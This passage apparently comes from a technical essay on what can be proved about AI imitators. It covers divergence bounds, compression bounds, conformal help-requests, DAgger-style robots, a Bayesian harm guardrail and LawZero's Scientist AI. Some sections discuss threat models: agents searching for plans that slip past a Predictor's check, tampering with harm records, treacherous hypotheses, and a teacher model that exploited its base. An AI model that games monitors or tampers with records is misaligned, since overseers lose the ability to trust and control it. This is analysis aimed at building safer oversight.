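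Centaur's simulations are better evidence. When it played the task by itself, the distribution of strategies across simulated players had the same two peaks, one for each strategy, as the distribution across people. A model that only predicted the average person would have failed this test. But the test compares only one summary of behaviour, and simulated players could match people on it while differing in other ways.

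The main criticism of Centaur, made in *Not Even Wrong* (2025), is that it models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people decide. The paper also argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. An imitation guarantee concerns only behaviour, so the missing mechanism is not an objection by itself. It matters when someone uses Centaur outside the experiments it was trained on, because a good fit to those experiments gives little reason to expect it to behave like people elsewhere. It might keep doing so if it reached its choices the way people do.

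### What finite samples can certify

Suppose a tester knows an imitator's probabilities exactly and wants to use N samples of human behaviour to prove a lower bound on the divergence from imitator to demonstrator. McAllester and Stratos show that if the method must work for any demonstrator, the bound will almost always be below ln N, however large the true divergence is.

The proof uses an altered demonstrator who behaves like the imitator with probability 1/N and like the real demonstrator otherwise. The altered demonstrator dominates the imitator, giving every text at least 1/N of the imitator's probability, so the divergence from imitator to altered demonstrator is at most ln N. But N samples from the altered demonstrator have at least a one-in-four chance of including no imitated behaviour, in which case they look exactly like samples from the real one. A method that seldom overstates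 the divergence for the altered demonstrator therefore can't reliably give a value above ln N for the real one.

The limit is 13.8 nats with a million samples and 20.7 with a billion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a similar limit of ln n for testers who have only samples from both distributions, as when an assistant's developer keeps its probabilities secret.

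This limit need not apply to the divergence from demonstrator to imitator if the tester can compute the imitator's probabilities. The demonstrator's entropy cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's, so this divergence is at least the imitator's loss minus the loss of any better predictor. If a better model's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower, the imitator's divergence on a thousand-token text is at least 50 nats. A modest sample is enough to estimate the average losses, as long as no single loss can be enormous.

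These are all ways to prove that the divergence is large, but a safety case requires proof that it is small. No finite sample can prove this for the divergence from imitator to demonstrator without further assumptions, because that divergence is infinite if the imitator has any chance, however small, of taking an action that the demonstrator would never take. An action that never appears in n test conversations could still have a probability of about 3/n (the p at which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> falls to 0.05), which is three in a million for a million conversations. If a careful demonstrator takes that action once in a billion conversations, the imitator could take it 3,000 times as often and still pass the test.

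Attackers and optimisers also search for situations unlike the test conversations, and the silent teacher trained from Mixtral may have reached one. Measurements can therefore show, often with very little data, that an imitator differs from its demonstrators, but they can't show that it is close to them everywhere. Showing that would take an argument that covers unsampled situations, such as a bound proved before deployment.

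## What can be proved directly about networks trained to imitate?

Some theorems apply to networks as developers train them, without a posterior or a mixture. They replace parts of the ideal imitator's guarantee, mostly by assuming more about where the data come from.

### Log loss over whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is one complete episode, such as a drive or a document, and the *horizon* H is its length in actions. Suppose a learner has a finite class of policies, for example every setting of a network's weights, and picks the one with the lowest log loss on n demonstrated trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

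D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories that the imitator produces and those that the demonstrator produces. If the demonstrator never causes some disaster, the imitator causes it in at most a share D² of its trajectories. If the demonstrator causes it with probability p, the imitator's probability is at most (√p + D)².

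The horizon H doesn't appear in the bound, unlike in earlier analyses of behavioural cloning. A car that drifts slightly off the demonstrator's line meets situations missing from its data, errs again and drifts further, so those analyses multiplied the error by H. Foster, Block and Misra avoid this factor by comparing whole trajectories. If the demonstrator is deterministic, it and the imitator act identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. Log loss suits this argument because the loss on a trajectory is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator assigns to all the actions in it together.

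The theorem requires that the class contain the demonstrator, that the learner find the exact minimum of the loss, and that the demonstrations be independent episodes from the environment where the imitator will act. In their experiments, Foster, Block and Misra met the first requirement by training one neural network to imitate another of the same architecture. The imitator's loss of reward grew with the horizon in a bracket-closing task, where longer sequences required a more complex network, but not in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. Nobody can ensure that the class contains a human demonstrator, and there is no proof that gradient descent finds the exact minimum.

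The theorem also requires a discouraging amount of data. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 1.12 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible settings, so ln |Π| is about 7.8 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Guaranteeing a D² of at most 0.01 would then take about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> trajectories, and guaranteeing one in a billion would take 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Networks evidently learn from much less, so counting weight settings must overstate how much they have to learn, but the theorem needs some such count.

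A Bayes mixture with equal prior weights on the same settings would have the same limit, 7.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> nats, but for the mixture that limit covers the total for all time. A frozen network with D² = 0.01 could cause a disaster in one trajectory out of a hundred for as long as it runs. The theorem therefore provides a substitute for the guarantee of a faithful copy in familiar conditions, but not for the finite lifetime total or any protection against a changed environment.

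Log-loss guarantees also fit robots poorly. If the demonstrator always steers at exactly 10 degrees, an imitator that always steers at 10.001 degrees is as far away in Hellinger distance as one that steers into a wall. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives this as the reason log-loss results are ill-suited to continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon for a broad class of learners, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) offers one way around this, which is to round the actions into bins and bound the rounding error.

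*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when some of a demonstrator's recorded actions are wrong, a guarantee without a horizon factor requires an extra condition on the corruption.

### When no network matches the demonstrator

Rohatgi and colleagues drop the first premise. Suppose the closest policy in the class is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the demonstrator. Ideally, with enough data, training would find a policy whose squared distance is a small multiple of ε². They show that minimising log loss can instead give a squared distance of about H · ε², even with unlimited data.

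For example, a driver makes trips of 1,000 actions, and one trip in a thousand is in fog, where she always chooses C. The class contains two policies. Policy 1 copies her perfectly in clear weather but gives C a probability of 1% in fog. Policy 2 copies her perfectly except on the first action of every trip, where it gives the correct action a probability of 2%.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
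| Trips where it imitates well | 99.9% | 2% |
| Extra log loss per trip, on average | 4.6 nats | 3.9 nats |
| Squared Hellinger distance (maximum 2) | 0.002 | 1.7 |

Policy 1 loses 4.6 nats on each of 1,000 actions in fog, which averages to 4.6 nats per trip over all trips. Policy 2 loses 3.9 nats once per trip. Minimizing log loss therefore selects policy 2, which begins almost every trip with a mistake.

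The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, avoids the problem in principle. It also compares policies by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories, but it passes the comparison through a bounded function so that a few trajectories can't dominate. The learned policy's distance from the expert is at most a constant times ε², plus the usual error from limited data. However, the method requires optimising one network against another over products of H ratios, which is impractical for large models.

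Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits each step separately can avoid the factor of H in general, even if it knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities. They acknowledge weaknesses in the proof, which uses a class with separate parameters for every step, unlike a transformer, and an ε² of only 2<sup>−H</sup>. With a horizon of 100, the amplified distance would be only about 10<sup>−28</sup>, too small to matter in practice. The failure of ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such a tiny mismatch, as the foggy trips show.

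More general methods don't help much if they have to be fast. For a simplified language model that only learns weights on fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can get the factor far below H, though their result does not rule out a factor such as √H. With two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K can reduce the factor to about H/K, but its running time grows steeply with K.

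*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues in reply that the factor of H comes from the choice of distance. It measures the error as the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator over the whole sequence, which is exactly what log loss minimises. By that measure, training finds a policy nearly as good as the best in the class, up to a constant factor, whatever the horizon. The foggy trips are consistent with this result, because policy 2 has the lower KL divergence.

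The two results agree about what training does but differ on whether that outcome counts as failure. For safety, the KL guarantee is useful when the best network in the class has a KL divergence of no more than about 0.01 nats over a whole trajectory. If the divergence is several nats, the guarantee permits a policy like the second one.

The amount of data needed still depends on the horizon H. Xu and colleagues prove that, under joint KL, the error from limited samples must grow in proportion to H, even when the class contains the demonstrator. Trajectories of 1,000 actions therefore need on the order of a thousand times as many demonstrations as a single decision to reach the same error.

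None of this limits the divergence from imitator to demonstrator, the direction bounded for the pessimistic imitator. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies that direction for a student model that copies a teacher model, and compares a student that sees the teacher's full probabilities with one that sees only its chosen actions. Its guarantees have no explicit horizon factor, but they contain constants that may grow with the horizon.

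### Bounds from compression

Compression bounds need no assumption that any network matches the demonstrator. Before training, the developer gives every possible network h a prior weight P(h), for example 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits. If training uses n independent examples and a loss between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + b · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

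whichever network h comes out of training. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a probability distribution over networks, with a KL divergence from the prior in place of ln(1/P(h)).

The developer can calculate P(h), unlike w(truth), because it is the weight of the network that training found. But P(h) is large enough to give a useful limit only if the network compresses well. With 10 million documents, storing the 7-billion-parameter network in full would make the square root about 62, so the limit on the loss would be 62 times the worst possible loss. The square root would be 0.59 if the network compressed to 10 million bits, and 0.19 at 1 million bits.

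A bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than what a trivial predictor achieves. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the history of non-vacuous bounds from small networks in 2017 to a 2022 bound of 40.9% on one image classifier's error rate on the ImageNet photographs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended non-vacuous bounds to language models by treating each document as one example.

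*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) identifies two problems with that approach. There are too few documents for tight bounds, and the compression methods needed to make the bounds non-vacuous changed how the model was trained and produced models that wrote poor text. The paper instead treats tokens as the examples, which makes n far larger, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds still apply to a compressed version of the model.

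A bound on an imitator's loss can be non-vacuous and still be far too loose for the safety argument. A predictor that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so a bound of 5 nats per token would be non-vacuous. Over a thousand tokens, that bound would allow a loss of 5,000 nats. Even a perfectly tight bound would include the demonstrators' entropy, which is unknown.

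The bound is also an average over data from the same source as the training set. It covers how well the network predicts the next token of text like the training text, when the demonstrators wrote everything before that token. It doesn't cover text that an attacker wrote or a long passage that the network generated itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* cautions that such bounds may not capture many aspects of a language model, including its biases.

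### Scoring a network while it learns

Total log loss can be computed for a network that keeps learning, just as it can for a mixture. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the procedure, called *prequential* (predictive sequential) coding. The untrained network predicts the first answer and its loss is recorded. It then trains on that answer, predicts the second, and so on. The total, in bits, is the length of a message that would convey all the answers to someone who already has the inputs and runs the same training in step with the sender.

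The totals can be small. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) encoded the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of what a uniform guess would need. For the same labels, the best code from variational inference, which approximates Bayesian inference, was six times as long as the code from ordinary training.

Exact scoring would require retraining the network after every example, so researchers usually retrain after blocks of data, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that developers may already have the losses they need. A training run usually records the loss on each batch just before the network trains on it, so if every batch is new, adding up the recorded losses gives the total.

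The network's regret against another predictor is its total loss minus that predictor's total loss on the same data. Suppose that over a million of a demonstrator's actions, an online network loses 500,000 nats and context tree weighting loses 520,000. The network's regret is then −20,000. This holds for the recorded sequence regardless of who chose it or whether any hypothesis was true. The developer can make the same comparison with any predictor they can run.

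The demonstrator is usually a person, and nobody can read off the probability a person gave to each action. Without those probabilities, we can't calculate the regret against the demonstrator, so we can't estimate the divergence. When the demonstrator is a model, the developer can log its probabilities and measure the regret directly.

A mixture's bound also holds before the data arrive, for every possible sequence, whereas the measured regret covers only the sequence that occurred. Typical loss curves also give little reason to expect a finite total. If the loss at action t is 2 + t<sup>−0.2</sup> nats, the part above 2 adds up to about 79,000 nats over the first million actions and 500,000 over the first ten million, and it grows without bound.

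*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that measured regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network, relative to the distribution of networks that the training algorithm tends to produce on the training inputs. So a network that learned quickly has a short description in this sense, and compression bounds depend on that length.

### Asking for help at a set rate

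Conformal prediction can turn any network's confidence into a rule for when to ask for help. Suppose a robot has records of 99 past situations and the demonstrator's choice in each. It scores each record as one minus the probability the network gave to the demonstrator's action, and uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. In a new situation, it lists every action whose score is at or below the threshold. If the list contains exactly one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

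The list contains the demonstrator's action with probability at least 90%, so the robot takes a wrong action at most 10% of the time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why. If the old and new situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (99 old and one new), so it falls at or below the 90th with probability 90/100. This holds regardless of the network's quality, though a poor network produces longer lists and asks more often. The robot can instead keep its rate of asking at 10% by scoring its own uncertainty and asking whenever the score is above the 90th lowest of the 99 old ones.

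This replaces the pessimistic imitator's guarantee that its top set contains the truth, and it needs no prior or w(truth). However, it guarantees only that the set contains the demonstrator's action in one situation, with a chosen probability. A failure rate of one in a billion would need about a billion recorded choices. The rate of asking also stays the same unless the network improves, whereas the pessimistic imitator's falls to zero.

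The 90% is also an average over possible sets of records. With 99 records, the true rate for a particular robot typically lies between 87% and 93%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual failure predictors built this way missed their target, and therefore preferred PAC-Bayes bounds, which let the designer make the share of bad predictors as small as desired.

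Exchangeability is the hardest premise to meet. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists three things that break it in robotics: each action affects the next situation, conditions change over time, and the demonstrator gives feedback only occasionally. One remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as a single record, as *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) does, but this uses up data quickly and still requires fresh episodes from the same environment. Another is to keep adjusting the threshold as errors occur, which aims to hold the long-run error rate near its target when conditions drift. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* extends this method to occasional feedback. A 1% target still allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and all of them could occur when they do the most harm.

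### Stopping when consistent policies disagree

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes the closest thing to a pessimistic imitator with ordinary training data. The imitator must act in a new environment whose dynamics may differ arbitrarily from those of the demonstration environment. For a deterministic demonstrator, it keeps every policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one to act and some of the others as *validators*, and it stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

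The learner can't use every remaining policy as a validator, so it has to pick validators that will object in time without knowing which policy is correct. If 99 validators and one more policy all come from the same distribution, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to object, so the extra one objects before all the validators on at most 1% of trajectories. A result from game theory then gives a way to draw validators so that this 1% bound holds for every remaining policy, including the correct one. For a 1% target and 95% confidence, the algorithm uses about 1,400 validators, however many policies there are.

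In the earlier case of ten billion policies, the top set almost certainly leaves out the one honest policy. The new method would tend to include it if the distracted moments in which the other policies would act dishonestly are common enough in the data used to choose the validators.

Collecting those data is the main burden. The learner needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, although the recordings can omit the actions, as dashboard-camera footage from a new city does. For the 7-billion-weight network, the guarantee at 1% would require about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> trajectories from each environment.

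Goel and colleagues also handle demonstrators who choose at random, by adding up small differences between policies along the trajectory until the total crosses a threshold. No efficient algorithm is known for this version, and they prove that the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ for a target of ε, even with a single decision. A related guarantee applies when the demonstrator takes over after the imitator stops. It limits the extra cost over the whole trajectory, so the imitator can only rarely steer into a situation that the demonstrator can't recover from.

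For deterministic policies, the guarantees weaken gradually if the demonstrator is outside the class. Soundness still holds only on average over trajectories like the recorded ones, so the validators may not flag a very rare danger.

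## Does any working system inherit the bounds?

The pessimistic imitator's guarantees require that the correct hypothesis is among those it considers, its posterior is exact, the threshold α is below w(truth), a demonstrator is always available, and the environment doesn't react to who is acting. Several systems resemble this imitator in some way, and we can check each against these premises.

### Robots that hand back control

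The working systems closest in behaviour to the idealized imitators are robots that learn by imitation and return control to a person when they are unsure. Many use versions of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the robot retrains on the larger dataset. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) added a safety rule that let the robot act only when several trained networks chose similar actions. They reported better safety and learning than other DAgger variants in simulations of a pendulum and a running robot.

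The rule lets the robot act only if the average of the networks' actions is within a set distance of the expert's action and the standard deviation of the networks' actions is below a second threshold. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action at every step, so the expert must be available throughout training. A robot working alone can check only the second condition, which is weaker than pessimism. Suppose 99 networks steer straight ahead and one steers 10 degrees left. The standard deviation is just under 1 degree, so with a threshold of 1 degree the robot drives on, whereas a pessimistic imitator with the disagreeing network in its top set would ask the expert.

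Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, points out that the second threshold is hard to set because a designer can't know in advance how far the networks' outputs will differ. CubeDAgger adds a term to the training loss that keeps every network's action within the threshold distance of the expert's, but stops all of them from matching it perfectly. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but the spread among the networks now depends partly on the loss, so it is a poorer guide to how many hypotheses still fit the data.

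CubeDAgger also changes the handover. Waiting for the demonstrator isn't safe in a dynamic task, because a person can't take over instantly and a sudden switch of commands can make a moving robot unstable. CubeDAgger therefore blends the expert's action with those of all the networks. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to scoop up balls with a net in 30 minutes of interaction with a human expert. But the blend can be an action that neither the expert nor any network proposed, and the pessimistic imitator's safety proof requires that no action ever gets more probability than the demonstrator gives it.

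Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, asks for expert help when a situation is novel, as judged by ensemble disagreement, or risky, as judged by an estimated chance of completing the task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both estimates. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how ensemble disagreement can mislead in a driving simulator. In one case, the expert stepped in when the car in front turned suddenly, but the ensemble's variance had given no warning. In another, high variance triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already handle.

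Their alternative, AIM, learns when to ask for help. A network scores each situation and action, and is trained to give scores near −1 to the expert's actions and near +1 to the learner's own actions when they differ too much from the expert's. A second loss term passes high scores back to earlier situations, so that the learner can ask before it makes a mistake. The learner asks when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of its scores on situations it has handled alone. Cai and colleagues report that requests fell as the learner improved. But some recorded situations always score above the 95th percentile, so the rule lacks Theorem 1's guarantee that the pessimistic imitator's requests die out.

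They allowed each method at most 2,000 steps of expert involvement, then tested the learner alone.

| Share of test runs that succeeded | Driving simulator | Grid of rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert | 84% | 78% |
| Plain imitation | 33% | 1% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | 82% | 63% |

These are averages over the best checkpoint from each of five training runs, which favours every method somewhat. The researchers used a trained network as the expert because people's behaviour varies a lot between trials. This let them query the expert at every moment, including when it braked or turned sharply. At those moments, AIM learned to match the expert's actions faster than the two ensemble methods did. These results don't include an estimate of the probability of a rare disaster, and 50 test drives per learner would be too few to produce one.

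Cai and colleagues cite a guarantee from earlier work. If an expert takes over whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's by more than ε, and returns control when it no longer does, the learner can recover the expert's policy for small enough ε. AIM ends interventions by this rule but uses its learned score to start them, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the learner should have asked for help and didn't.

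*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) moves further from pessimism. Its robot explores a partly unknown environment and learns from recorded data when to request help to maximise expected reward. The learned policy accounts for the operator's skill and whether help is likely to speed up the task. A pessimistic imitator would ask whenever its top hypotheses disagreed, even if the operator could do little to help.

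### A cautious hypothesis as a guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the pessimistic imitator's mathematics to a *guardrail*, a check that approves or blocks actions proposed by another system. The hypotheses are now about the world, and each gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Harm can be any yes-or-no event.

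They compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is always safe, but it blocks nearly everything if some members have wild theories, so the bounds also depend on how plausible each theory is.

The first bound applies when the observations are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed source. The guardrail picks the "cautious hypothesis", the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. This product is at least as large as the correct hypothesis's, so if the cautious hypothesis has no more weight than the correct one, it must predict at least as high a probability of harm. With i.i.d. data, the correct hypothesis eventually has the highest weight and keeps it, so from then on the cautious hypothesis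 never underestimates the probability of harm.

For example, suppose the correct hypothesis has weight 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 0.1, and a rival has weight 0.4 and predicts 0.5. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.06 and 0.20, so the guardrail uses the rival's 0.5, which is too cautious but safe. Early on, the correct hypothesis might have weight 0.1 and predict 0.5, while the rival has weight 0.9 and predicts 0.1. The products are then 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the rival's 0.1, a fifth of the true risk.

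The theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins. On average, each observation shifts the log odds between the correct hypothesis and a rival by the KL divergence between them. If a rival starts with a million times the correct hypothesis's weight and the divergence is 0.01 nats per observation, the correct hypothesis takes about 1,400 observations to overtake it. The i.i.d. assumption also rules out a hypothesis that predicts correctly for years and then changes, the hard case for the pessimistic imitator.

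The second pair of bounds drops that assumption, so the data may depend on what the agent did earlier. The argument behind Theorem 2 still shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct hypothesis's posterior weight never falls below δ · w(truth). This leads to a weak bound,

P<sub>truth</sub>(harm) ≤ max<sub>h</sub> [ posterior(h) · P<sub>h</sub>(harm) ] / (δ · w(truth)).

With δ = 0.05 and w(truth) of one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 if any hypothesis with more than one twenty-millionth of the posterior weight assigns probability 1 to harm.

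The stronger bound uses the top set. If α is below δ · w(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability in the top set is at least the true harm probability at every step and in every context, even if an attacker chooses the contexts. But this bound requires a correct hypothesis about how the world responds to an action, whereas the pessimistic imitator needs only a correct model of a person.

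Bengio and colleagues also consider a faulty record of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the record shows harm. Their predictions are the same until the record first fails, so no earlier data can separate them. Afterwards, the hypothesis about the record fits the data better. But with a small enough α, both are in the top set until the first failure. If tampering with the record is harmful under the hypothesis about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

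### The exploding bandit

Their experiment meets the premises by design. An agent chooses among 10 arms, each with 10 known yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. If a reward exceeds a threshold set near the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a limit.

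Over 10,000 episodes per setting, even a guardrail that knew the hidden list did badly with a limit of 0.1. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or 93%. With much lower limits, the same guardrail had almost no explosions. A guardrail that used the plain Bayes mixture's estimate had no explosions at low limits and many at higher ones.

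The top-set guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on α. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain mixture, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. guardrail, whose assumptions didn't hold here, was about as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a low α.

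The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is positive only if α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. For larger α, the estimate was on average high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. It was mostly high enough for the less dangerous arms, but a large α usually led to an underestimate for arms with a true explosion risk of 50%.

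Bengio and colleagues name six problems to solve before such a bound could protect a real system:

- Limiting overcaution. Some simple hypotheses that fit any amount of data may count harmless actions as harmful. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.
- Estimating the posterior efficiently. They propose training a network to do it.
- Finding the cautious hypothesis while the system runs, which requires a search for every decision.
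- Working with partial theories, because a complete explanation of the data is too large to compute with.
- Turning a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability.
- Correcting for the errors of a learned estimator, including errors that the agent has learned to exploit.

### Pessimism in a language model

In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained in a way that reflected the pessimistic imitator, and that they hoped for a major industry effort to build one.

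They were wary of using an ensemble in place of the top set, and even a good ensemble would be awkward. A developer might take two base models and give each next token the lower of their two probabilities. The leftover probability at each token, which is the chance that the system asks a person, would equal the total variation distance between the models' predictions. If that is 2%, the system would ask about 20 times in a thousand tokens, and it would finish only about two in a billion thousand-token answers without asking. At 0.1%, it would finish 37% of them without asking. Adding models can raise the leftover probability but never lower it.

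The leftover probability causes a further problem when the pessimistic imitator serves as the base policy for reinforcement learning. If two models in the top set are each certain of a different next token, any policy that picks a token has an infinite KL divergence from the base. The learner therefore needs the option not to act, and ideally it would ask a demonstrator instead. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behaviour could limit what such a system achieves.

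### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is working on a different design, in which a network is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design, called *Scientist AI*, as a safer path than general-purpose agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety argument for its central part, the *Predictor*.

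The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the posterior obtained by conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. Before training, a separate process labels direct measurements, computed results and proofs as facts, and most other text as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, the dataset would record that a Flat Earth Society page said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, but would not include that claim as a fact.

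A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record. When the record is of someone claiming X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among its proposals, so training also teaches the Predictor to estimate whether X is true. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

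The Predictor is therefore not an imitator, and its safety bound doesn't limit its distance from any demonstrator. In principle, someone could ask it what a particular person would do next and act on the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token predictions can be recovered from a good Predictor. But the accuracy of those answers depends on the assumption that the share of questions with a sizeable error goes to zero as training continues. A rare question could still get a confident wrong answer, because the assumption limits errors only on average.

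### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument requires a loss that is zero only at the exact posterior and a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model. Most importantly, training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers may train it to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not choose the version whose answers led to the results they preferred.

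The paper gives an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number toward +10 from both directions, because any pull toward +10 on one side of 0 has a matching pull toward −10 on the other. It can steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, since any real network makes asymmetric errors.

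When the Predictor is deployed, a guardrail uses it to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the harm is still too likely with the guardrail in place. To cause a harm that takes many steps, it would have to consistently understate the risk on many separate questions.

The bound comes from grouping all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the probability that training ends at a dangerous Predictor is also at most C × R.

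The safety case depends on C and R being small. Suppose a harm requires the Predictor to understate the risk on 40 questions, and in each band an understatement is as likely as an overstatement, independently for each question. Then R is 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. Even if C is a million, the bound is about one in a million. If the harm takes only three understatements, R is 1/8 and the bound is useless. The paper excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause.

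I think independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. A network uses the same weights for every question, so one tendency to underestimate risk could produce all 40 understatements. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence, but they need something with a similar effect. They argue that C is small because training gets no signal from consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. C plays the same role as the ratio between gradient descent and posterior sampling in the experiments on handwritten digits, where that ratio was also not measured for rare functions.

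### What the argument leaves out

The argument still holds with approximation errors, as long as they are not coordinated. It doesn't cover unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which the designers propose to handle with wide safety margins and by withholding answers. The bound also defines safety relative to the posterior, not the real world, so it leaves out dangers that the data are insufficient to reveal.

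This matters for Christiano's argument that a simplicity prior gives weight to treacherous hypotheses. If he is right, the problem is in the posterior itself, and a Predictor that matched it perfectly would have it too. The paper assumes that the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, that the class of causal models contains a correct one (realizability again), and that nobody has selected the data to steer the posterior toward harm.

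The Predictor would be most useful as part of an agent, with ordinary code calling it to check the plans of another, untrusted AI. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work, along with hostile questions, deliberate misuse and interactions between several Predictors. I expect agent safety to be the hardest of these problems. Under the bound, Predictors with coordinated errors are rare, but an agent that searches for a plan that will pass the check can exploit uncoordinated errors too, by finding the scattered cases where the Predictor happens to underestimate the risk. The teacher that learned to stay silent exploited its base model in a similar way.

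As of July 2026, the evidence for Scientist AI was a theoretical argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the safety case and describes proposed experiments, but reports no results. The paper specifies what the labelling process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its suggested tests include checking whether a Predictor gives consistent answers when the same claim is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "someone said X" from "X". LawZero also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this claim depends on the same conditions as the bound.

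The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written before the 2026 safety case, makes two main objections. It argues first that the proposal doesn't work out what would happen if it succeeded, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. It argues second that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The author also doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers that doubt, because the Predictor must learn to reason about its own published answers, among other things. The first objection still stands for agents that others might build on the Predictor.

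### The systems against the premises

In the table, "not needed" means the system's own bound holds without that premise. The table includes context tree weighting because its bound is exact and the algorithm takes little compute to run.

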